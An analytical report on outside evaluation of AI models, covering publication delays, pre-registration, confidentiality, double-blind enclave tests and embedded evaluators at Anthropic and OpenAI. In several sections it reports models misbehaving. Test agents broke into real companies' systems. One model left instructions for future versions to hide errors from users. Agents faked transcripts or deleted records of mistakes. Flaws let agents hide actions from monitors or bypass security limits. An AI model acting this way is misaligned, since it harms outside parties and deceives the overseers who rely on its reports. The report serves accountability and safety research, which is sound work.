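AI evaluations also give developers more room than drug trials do to present results favorably. A drug trial normally has one main outcome, such as a depression score, which the researchers have to choose beforehand. A model evaluation may include dozens of tests with no agreed threshold for failure, so the developer can emphasize whichever results look best without changing any numbers.

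### The cost of delay

Until a late report is published, it has the same effect on the public record as a missing one. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments a month, three of them unfavourable. Favourable reports take one month to appear and unfavourable ones take seven, because the developer raises more objections to them. After a year, readers have 77 favourable reports and 15 unfavourable ones, so 16% of the published reports are unfavourable, compared with 30% of all assessments. For models assessed from the sixth month onwards, readers have 42 favourable reports and no unfavourable ones. The record is least reliable for the newest models, which people are deciding whether to use.

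Models also lose the lead quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of language model performance, changed hands 17 times after February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November 2026, according to Globaia.

Some papers at Google DeepMind reportedly had to wait six months, nearly four times that median. An evaluation of the leading model delayed that long would probably describe a model that several others had since overtaken. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, after GPT-4, and it lasted only a little over three months.

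But a model remains on sale after it loses the lead, and businesses may keep it inside their products for much longer. These users can still learn about its faults from a late report. The report can also help people judge the next model, because a fault may survive from one version to another. For instance, the UK institute found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused to help with safety research at similar rates, so a late report on Sonnet 4.5 would have been a useful warning about Opus 4.5.

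Late reports can also help readers check the developer's honesty. If a report shows that a model hid its mistakes before release and the system card didn't mention this, readers have a reason to distrust the next system card, and a court or regulator may have a reason to ask for the records. But the report comes too late for customers who have already relied on the model.

If a report has to wait while the company fixes a security flaw, the evaluator could still publish a short description of the harm when the model is released and add the method later. Customers would learn, for example, that the model sometimes deletes records of its mistakes, but not which prompts make it do so.

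### Registering evaluations in advance

Much of this damage occurs because readers don't know what is missing. Advance registration would address that. Before testing starts, the evaluator would file a dated plan with an independent body. The plan would specify the model version, the tests, the number of runs, the results that would count as unfavourable and the report's due date.

If all 100 assessments in the opening example were on a register, readers who saw 78 reports would know that 22 were missing. Late reports would appear as overdue. Even without knowing the publication rates, readers could work out that between 15 and 37 of the 100 assessments were unfavourable. Dye's explanation for silence would also be much weaker, because a developer could no longer imply that it had never run a registered test.

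Registration also makes it harder to change how results are interpreted after seeing them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires a model report to state which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the evaluators registered these interpretations beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. If a developer had registered that a score above 60 would be dangerous, it would find it harder to justify calling a score of 65 safe.

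Medicine's experience is encouraging. Leading journals began to require advance registration of trials in 2005, and a 2007 US law required registration and basic reporting of results for many trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 trials that were not positive, or 47%, compared with 11% for older drugs. Journal articles exaggerated the newer drugs' effect size by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

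Registration probably contributed to the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity may also have changed the companies' behaviour. Four drugs are a small sample. The law was also weakly enforced, since the US government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

Researchers have begun to adapt pre-registration to AI. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposed it for machine learning, and María Victoria Carro and colleagues have written PREP-eval, a protocol for AI evaluations that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists as under review. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, registered its methods and disclosed where it departed from them. But according to *Reproducibility* (2025), the journals and conferences that publish AI research did not require registration. The paper acknowledges that registration can make projects longer and more stressful,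 though researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. An evaluator with only three days of access could avoid most of the delay by writing the plan before access begins.

A public plan could let a developer prepare its model for the test, and it might reveal an unannounced model. The independent body could therefore keep the plan sealed for a limited time. Evaluators would also need freedom to pursue unexpected findings and report them, as long as they labelled them as unplanned. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, discovered the faked transcripts only after their work had begun.

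Developers could still evade the register by running tests privately and registering only those they expected to pass. To prevent this, the register would have to cover developers' internal safety tests as well as outsiders' tests, and someone would need enough access to developers' logs to find unregistered tests. Registration also can't show that a published result is true, or force a developer to release a missing one.

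Registered Reports, a system used in medical research, could help with the last problem. A journal reviews a study's question and methods and makes a preliminary decision to publish before anyone knows the result. More than 300 journals have adopted the system or offer it as an option. An AI developer could likewise agree to publication when the evaluator registers the plan, before knowing whether the report will be embarrassing. The developer would keep the right to remove the kinds of secrets listed in the contract.

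## Reasons for confidentiality, and ways to give access without leaks

Developers who ask for secrecy usually have a good reason for some of it. But the reason rarely covers everything they withhold, and it may stop applying long before the secrecy ends. The table gives a rough guide to how much secrecy each common reason justifies.

| Ground | Restriction it justifies | For how long | Does it cover the conclusion? |
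|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Keeping weights on protected machines, vetting evaluators | As long as the weights are worth stealing | No |
| Trade secrets | Removing details of methods | Until a fixed date, or until rivals know them | Only if the secret is what the evaluator measured |
| Help for weapons or attacks | Removing instructions | Until a fix, usually within 90 days; indefinitely if no fix is possible | Only if it points to an open weakness |
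| Users' privacy | Removing identities, limiting copies of records | Indefinitely | No |
| Legal liability | Confidential legal advice, time to warn people harmed | Days | No |
| Market-sensitive news | An embargo and a ban on trading | Until a public announcement, within days | Yes, briefly |
| Misreading of early results | A right to comment and reply | A week or two | No |

### What each ground covers

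Model weights are the easiest case for confidentiality. Reporting that a model lies doesn't require publishing its weights, so a developer can keep them secret for years without removing anything from a report. But this secrecy limits the tests that outside evaluators can run. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) observes that the tension between access and security makes many developers hesitant to grant deep access. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) knew of no outside evaluator that had received a leading model's unencrypted weights so that the evaluator could keep its test questions secret.

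A training method is harder to separate from the findings, since the evaluator may need it to explain a fault. But the developer can redact the explanation and leave the description of the fault in the report. The conclusion itself would reveal a trade secret only when the secret is what the evaluator set out to measure. METR's study of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research came close to this, because rivals would like to know the answer, but Anthropic still let METR publish its highest-level conclusions.

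Charnock and colleagues raise the subtler worry that evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Redacting reports wouldn't prevent this. Assigning different staff to rival developers would help, but that is difficult for an organisation as small as Apollo.

How long material that helps attackers should stay confidential depends on whether anyone can fix the problem. Details of a software flaw are much less dangerous once the developer has repaired it, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. An evaluator can immediately publish the conclusion that a model gives useful help with pathogens, because nobody can make a pathogen from that conclusion alone. A conclusion needs more care if it points attackers to a weakness that is still open, such as a safety filter that fails in one language. The evaluator could report that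 the filter fails but wait to name the language until the filter is repaired.

Privacy is seldom a reason to keep records from a vetted evaluator, even when it is a reason to control what the public sees. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it withheld most of the transcripts from the public for the time being to protect the companies its models had broken into, and promised to release one with light redactions. But it was also discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts.

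Some checks may not require anyone to read private data. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) tests SealCall, a system that turns an AI agent's proposed action into numbers and scores the action's risk while the numbers are encrypted. The training and test data were 1,252 recorded actions, so the results can't show what a live agent would do after SealCall rejected an action. SealCall also judges actions one at a time, but an investigator often needs to understand a whole incident.

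Legal liability justifies confidential advice and a short delay to warn the people harmed. Anthropic identified the break-ins on 24 July 2026, notified the companies on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, although it had not yet reached one of them. That timetable makes it hard to defend a delay of months on grounds of liability. Injured people often need the findings that expose a developer to lawsuits, so liability is a poor reason to remove them.

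Market sensitivity is the only reason for confidentiality that regularly applies to an evaluator's conclusion itself. If an evaluator found a serious fault in a product of a listed company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, anyone who knew before the public could profit by selling shares. This justifies forbidding evaluators to trade and holding the report until everyone can read it at the same time. Holding it longer would worsen the problem by giving the company's own staff more time to profit in the same way.

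Developers also fear that readers will misunderstand early results, and some tests are bad. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which reveals little about an agent that works through a long task. But developers publish early interpretations too. On 30 July Anthropic judged that the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow goal. Anthropic was right to publish its first view, which it marked as provisional, and to revise it later. An outside evaluator can also publish provisional findings and revise them, with the developer's objections printed alongside.

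### When tests reached the real internet

Security is the developers' strongest reason for confidentiality, and the incidents of July 2026 strengthened it. The three break-ins that Anthropic reported happened in or through a test environment run by an outside contractor, the security firm Irregular. In each test, the model was instructed to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was also told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

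In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one. The two companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the attacks.

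Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed led to these break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluator making 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of causing at least one. This estimate is rough, because the risk depended on a few faulty set-ups and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among sessions it had missed. But evaluators run hacking tests many thousands of times, so even this small risk per run is too large.

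OpenAI (2026) reported similar incidents on 4 August. One of its models had attacked a real website during a test by Irregular, again because the fictional target shared a name with a real one. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute had given agents internet access so that they could work more like human attackers. Of 19 actions outside the permitted scope, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and another developer's models took the rest. Sol used an access token that another agent had left in public, and it put attack code on a server reachable from the internet, but that attack failed. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it on 28 July, but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August.

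Google later had a similar problem. According to the Slovenian news report *Umetna inteligenca Gemini vdrla v tri podjetja*, Gemini guessed login details for websites that it treated as part of a test and entered three companies' systems. Google said it was changing its testing procedures.

Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. By 31 August it had resumed the external ones, on new conditions for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened safeguards against hacking:

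- The test runs in a sealed environment, normally without internet access, and the evaluator checks the seal before every evaluation.
- Beforehand, the evaluator has the model try to escape from the environment under close supervision, and confirms that the task can be solved.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed. They tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it can't.
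- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

These conditions fit the failures well. Anthropic says checking the internet connections and monitoring the runs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A halt of less than six weeks was also reasonable, since another mistake would have harmed strangers. OpenAI announced less in August. It said it would review how it approves internet access and weakened safeguards, isolates tests, and handles incidents, but its post contained no new rules.

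The case for a halt doesn't extend to every kind of outside examination. Testing a model for flattery or reading old logs can't lead to a break-in at a company, and Anthropic halted neither. Bringing the tests in-house wouldn't be enough to prevent break-ins, because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI ran itself. The last condition is even a reason to give evaluators deeper access, since they can't monitor a model's reasoning without seeing it.

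The new conditions also have drawbacks. A sealed environment is less realistic, and an evaluator who wants internet access must now arrange it with Anthropic, which gives the company more influence over the design of the test. An evaluator with a three-day window doesn't have time to prepare the environment, so this should be done before the window opens. A halt protects the public only if releases wait as well. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 the day after its August post. The post gave no date for the resumption, so outsiders can't tell how long external hacking tests of that model had been possible.

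### Working on the developer's machines

The simplest way to prevent leaks is to have the evaluator work at the developer's offices or on a laptop that the developer controls, and take out only approved notes. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, including background checks, escorts, rooms for reading documents, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and records of every file opened. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends combining on-site work with technical and legal protections.

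A limit on outgoing data is especially useful for chains of thought, because a single one may reveal little but a rival could train a model on a large collection. According to MINT Research's summary of a proposal by Apollo, evaluators could read raw chains of thought in bulk on machines controlled by the developer, with a cap on how fast data can leave. If the cap were one megabyte a day, an evaluator could take out a 200-page report in an afternoon, but would need about four days for one transcript of a million tokens and eleven years for a thousand.

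The drawback is that the developer can watch the evaluator work. The record of opened files shows which suspicions the evaluator is investigating, and a dishonest manager could use it to prepare excuses or remove files the evaluator has not yet opened. A third party could hold the record instead and open it only if there are signs of a leak.

### Sending the code to the data

The evaluator can also send the developer a program to run on the records, and the developer returns only the result. Trask and colleagues describe a medical platform, MedPerf, that already works this way, testing AI models on patient data that never leaves the institution holding it. An AI developer could give the evaluator invented logs in the right format, so the evaluator can write and test the program before sending it.

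Even totals can reveal confidential information about a single customer. Suppose the program counts 412 harmful replies among all customers and 411 when it leaves out one hospital. The evaluator can then tell that the hospital received one. The developer can prevent this by adding a small random error to each count, a technique called differential privacy. The error barely affects a total in the hundreds.

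This method suits questions that the evaluator can state in advance, such as how often agents contacted forbidden computers, but it is less suited to finding unexpected problems. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, would probably not have sent a program to look for faked transcripts before they knew that agents faked them. The developer also chooses which records the program reads, so even an accurate count can be based on incomplete records.

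### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in its next model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and inflate that model's score. An evaluator who tests a model through its API sends the questions to the developer in readable form. Until 2026, Google relied on contracts and promises not to log the questions, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

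That August, Google DeepMind and AVERI announced an evaluation in which neither side saw the other's secrets. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Each chip contains a secret key, which the enclave uses to sign a hash of the software it is running. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and checking the signed hash is called attestation.

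Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its questions and its own code.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint and compares it with the software they agreed on.
4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model or the questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
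5. Each party uploads its secrets and code in encrypted form. It may hide parts of the code from the other.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. An automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Both parties must approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose.

AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from a reserve that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. They covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google kept the model's weights and code hidden. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could see neither the questions nor the replies. AVERI decrypted and graded the replies. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation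 with its own secret questions.

The pilot fell short of this design in several ways.

| What AVERI needed to know | What supported it | What remained unverified |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave is genuine | A signed attestation report | Google's own services signed and verified the report |
| It runs the agreed software | Fingerprints that match published values | Outsiders can't rebuild the operating system to confirm what its fingerprint stands for |
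| Hidden code can't send the questions out | A list of approved functions | Some of Google's code was neither inspected nor limited to the list |
| The model is the one customers use | Nothing in the seven steps | Whether Google supplied the same weights |

The first row matters most. Enclaves protect a customer against a dishonest cloud company, because the company would need the chip maker's help to cheat. But here Google was both the cloud company and the developer under examination. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that a software fingerprint is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit of the code. AVERI knew it could not inspect all of Google's code and accepted the arrangement.

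Isaac and colleagues overstate the pilot's protection when they claim that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", because that protection depends partly on code that only Google has read. There is no sign that Google cheated, and the system protects well against the more likely danger of test questions accidentally entering training data. It would be a less convincing defence against a developer determined to deceive its auditor.

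Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, in *Attestable Audits*, propose closing the last gap in the table by running the audit in an enclave and letting users verify that the model answering them is one that passed. Attestation could also help with white-box tests by showing that the agreed program produced any summary of activations the developer shares.

The technology has advanced quickly. In 2024, a trial by Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five public test questions. Two years later, a pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite protected real secrets on both sides. But that model fits on a single processor and had been on general sale for a year. The largest models need many processors, which the pilot did not attempt. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles. A developer that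 refuses because of the extra computing therefore has a weak case, at least for small models.

None of the parties published a safety score. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the public learned how the test worked but not how often Gemini gave harmful replies. AVERI took no payment, so money doesn't explain why the results stayed confidential. The parties may have agreed to test the method first, which would be sensible for a pilot.

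The silence also follows from step 7, in which the parties choose who receives the result. The enclave will keep an embarrassing score as secret as the weights. If the parties agreed beforehand, the same software could send the score straight to a public register, and the developer couldn't block publication after seeing it. The contract or the law would determine whether this happens.

### A neutral judge of redactions

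Somebody still has to decide what may appear in the report. A developer can claim that embarrassing findings are trade secrets, and an evaluator may reveal information without understanding its value. A contract could therefore let a neutral reviewer settle disputes.

For each disputed passage, the developer would explain what harm publication would cause, and the evaluator would explain why readers need the passage. The reviewer could then restore it, remove it or order a less precise version, such as a range instead of an exact figure. Afterwards, the reviewer would publish the number of cuts made for each reason and state whether any cut weakened the conclusions.

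In the report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI redacted the investigators' reasons for lowering their estimate of the agents' lost activity. A reviewer could have checked the calculation and reported whether it supported the lower figure, without revealing anything about OpenAI's systems. In a double-blind evaluation, where the developer isn't allowed to see the questions, a reviewer could also inspect any that the developer believes are faulty.

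Choosing the reviewer is difficult because few people can judge whether a paragraph would help a rival, and many of those who can have worked for a developer. Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested a rule under which the companies being audited "can pay but not select" their auditors. The same rule would suit reviewers. For example, several developers could fund a panel, and a public body could assign its members to cases.

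The rules should also reflect how serious a mistake would be. If a reviewer wrongly removes a failure rate, an appeal can restore it the following month, but nobody can withdraw published instructions for a weapon. A disputed passage about weapons or an unrepaired flaw should therefore stay out until the reviewer has ruled. If the dispute concerns money or reputation, the evaluator should be free to publish once the deadline passes without a ruling.

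Courts already do something similar. For example, the judge in the Meta case planned to examine each disputed message separately. But a judge can order a company to comply, while a private reviewer has only the authority the developer agreed to in the contract.

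## Evaluators placed inside the companies

A neutral reviewer can rule only on material that an evaluator has already found. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies so that they could find more. Embedded evaluators, as the industry calls them, spend weeks or months with a developer and can read internal records, test models still in training and talk to staff.

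Evaluators can use internal records to answer questions that they could not answer by testing a finished model. For example, if a model scores well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, outsiders need training data to learn whether the developer trained it to do well on that test, according to John Steidley of the research group Palisade Research, cited in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who received only the finished model might never have learned of this.

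### The pledges and the Accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge on 12 September in an essay calling for slower AI development. He said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems, Boise State Public Radio reported. OpenAI said days later that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

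OpenAI soon added conditions. On 22 September it published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. OpenAI also wanted to agree on scope and access with evaluators before testing began. That is a normal request to make of a contractor, but it already suggested narrower access than an employee has. An employee can follow a problem from one team's records to another's.

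A week later, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". One of its four safety measures encouraged each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (CNBC, 2026), but the accord didn't specify how evaluators should work. A company could satisfy the measure by hiring an evaluator of its choice, giving them a narrow task and publishing very little.

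### Accenture and the researchers' letter

Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's" and could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. But it was still working out many of the details.

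On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. By October it had more than 200 signatures. Reuters and The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported these conditions:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
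- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.
- It should control its findings independently.
- It should have broad access to the companies.
- It should have protection from retaliation.

Accenture clearly has trouble meeting the second condition. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic had formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. Accenture therefore sells services that depend on the product its evaluators examine. It could lose customers over a report that Claude deceives its users, even if Anthropic never complained.

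It is less clear whether the arrangement meets the third condition. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which the condition allows if the fee doesn't depend on what the evaluators find. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. That would give Anthropic less control over the evaluators' fees, but Accenture would still have an interest in selling Claude.

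Anthropic's choice of Accenture has a practical defence, because the independent groups are small. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, even after raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to CNBC. Accenture can supply far more people, and it knows how businesses use AI. The deal is also not exclusive, since Anthropic said it would name other evaluators and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture would be a reasonable choice for routine tests that others can repeat, but a poor one for judging whether Anthropic has kept its promises, because readers would have to trust Accenture's judgement.

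Non-profits also face doubts about their independence. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, has cast doubt on whether METR is independent, pointing to its links with people who work at Anthropic or invest in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives give it money, and it planned to pay for its embedded work at Anthropic itself.

### The dispute over publication

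Two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that on 5 October, despite the promises of editorial freedom, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed, according to one of them.

Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

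Neither reply rules out what the sources described. Anthropic denied only that the description fitted all its talks, and it confirmed that it wanted approval over some reports. Faculty, the evaluator with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic, will have less freedom to publish than METR if it counts as a new firm. OpenAI could control much of a report without approving the full text if the contract defines confidential information broadly enough. Reuters saw one contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

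But the sources were anonymous, and a company's opening position in a negotiation is weak evidence of what it will finally accept. Later that month, Anthropic announced terms for METR that gave Anthropic no veto over findings on risks and incidents, which supports the claim that its position had changed.

OpenAI's description of its usual practice doesn't fit a review it hosted that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside the company to examine how it monitored its agents. The researchers could access internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

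The two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. These findings are good evidence that embedded evaluators can find flaws a developer has missed, even in three weeks. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

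OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary more than two months after the work ended. The evaluators had agreed to this, and had also agreed not to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently, so readers could not tell how much the company had removed. OpenAI's October statement may describe its practice in other evaluations, or what it planned to do next.

Reuters also reported that two precautions were under discussion to stop embedded evaluators from carrying secrets to a rival. Company employees would watch the evaluators work, and an evaluator embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time. The second rule would be a modest precaution against leaks if it applied only to individuals. But if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody could compare the two from the inside.

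### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce had published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* three days earlier, and thezvi quotes Apollo's announcement at length. The table combines these accounts with press reports.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
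|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second review, of monitoring, still under negotiation | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the model's internals |
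| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Not reported | Six weeks; a further eight or so planned for early 2027 | Not reported |
| Access to models and records | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records, all for that run | Selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
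| Contact with staff | Employees OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest others | Not reported | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Publication | Two reports, with methods, limits and unanswered questions | Findings, after redaction | Findings, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI | Findings as the work goes on |

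Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are definite enough for evidence to count against them. For the first, OpenAI will provide records of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour. Apollo could check, for instance, whether the model earned higher rewards when it hid a mistake than when it admitted one.

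The claim that models have not attempted subversion is harder to support, because a single missing record could show an attempt. Apollo's access covers agreed models and periods, so a finding of no attempts would apply only to those. OpenAI can also withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, though it agreed not to do so just because the information was unfavourable. Apollo may not be able to tell whether a stated reason is the real one.

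METR's assignment covers one training run in depth. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can test checkpoints from the middle of training. OpenAI identified the run by its size, which is better than letting the company pick whichever run looked cleanest. But METR can't tell from one run how often such behaviour occurs across OpenAI's training.

Transluce will check whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. Its later review would cover how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether to release a model. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had never released. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception by such a model, only OpenAI would learn of it.

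Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its specialists study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. This could make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check on the company. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down.

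The agreements also use much of the evaluators' capacity. Apollo had 15 to 20 staff at the start of 2026. If it hasn't grown much since then, placing six people at OpenAI for four months occupies about a third of its staff. An evaluator that has committed so many people to one company will find it harder to withdraw if access turns out to be poor.

### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation or Apollo can establish it independently.

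Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo may publish this, subject to redaction, only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence, such as a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo may say only that the company declined an attestation and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

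The rule works best when Apollo can check the remark for itself, which depends on its access. If August lies outside the agreed period, Apollo may have no right to the records that would settle the question, and OpenAI would then control both ways of getting the remark into the report.

OpenAI could make Apollo's right to mention refusals less useful by also refusing to confirm harmless remarks. Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm 20 remarks, five of which are damaging, and OpenAI refuses to confirm four of those five. If it confirms all 15 harmless remarks, every refusal concerns a damaging one, and readers who notice the pattern will realize this. If it also refuses to confirm ten of the harmless remarks, only four of the 14 refusals (29%) concern damaging ones, and OpenAI could plausibly say that refusing was routine. To prevent this, OpenAI could give a reason for each refusal, and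 Apollo could publish the number of refusals and the reasons.

A request for attestation may also expose the employee, because OpenAI knows which employees it has authorised to talk and may be able to guess who mentioned the monitor. The rule does not protect sources. Apollo could reduce the risk by looking for records first and asking OpenAI only when there is no other way to confirm the remark.

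### How close this comes to an employee's access

According to ITPro, OpenAI said that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, checkpoints and monitoring systems. This is far more than black-box access, but it differs from an employee's access, most clearly in access to people and communications.

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI would therefore be involved before such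 an employee could explain a worry about a manager's decision to Apollo.

There are reasons to limit access to these channels, since internal messages contain personal matters and legal advice as well as evidence about safety. Ordinary employees can't read everything either, but they can usually ask a colleague an unplanned question. OpenAI could have come closer to its promise by opening the channels where staff discuss training and safety incidents to evaluators, while keeping personnel and legal channels closed.

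None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though thezvi considers checking this the main job of an embedded evaluator. The agreements are therefore for evaluating models, tests and monitoring more than for auditing the company's conduct. Anthropic had described embedded evaluation in September as a way to check a company's conduct, but its announcement with Accenture didn't show how the checks would work.

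In October, METR had proposed assessing unreleased models through a broad survey of misalignment, to learn the worst that a developer's agents could plausibly do. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, METR wanted evaluators running their own experiments to have, ideally, as much access to the developer's code and infrastructure as an employee researching the same subject. This would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

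The proposal defines "employee-like" access by comparing the evaluator with an employee who studies the same question, who would need the training code but perhaps not the company's finances. METR's agreement falls short of that standard in two ways. It covers one training run, whereas the proposal called for a survey, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive". OpenAI also listed access to checkpoints and records for the run but did not mention the training code, which METR would need to repeat an experiment under changed conditions.

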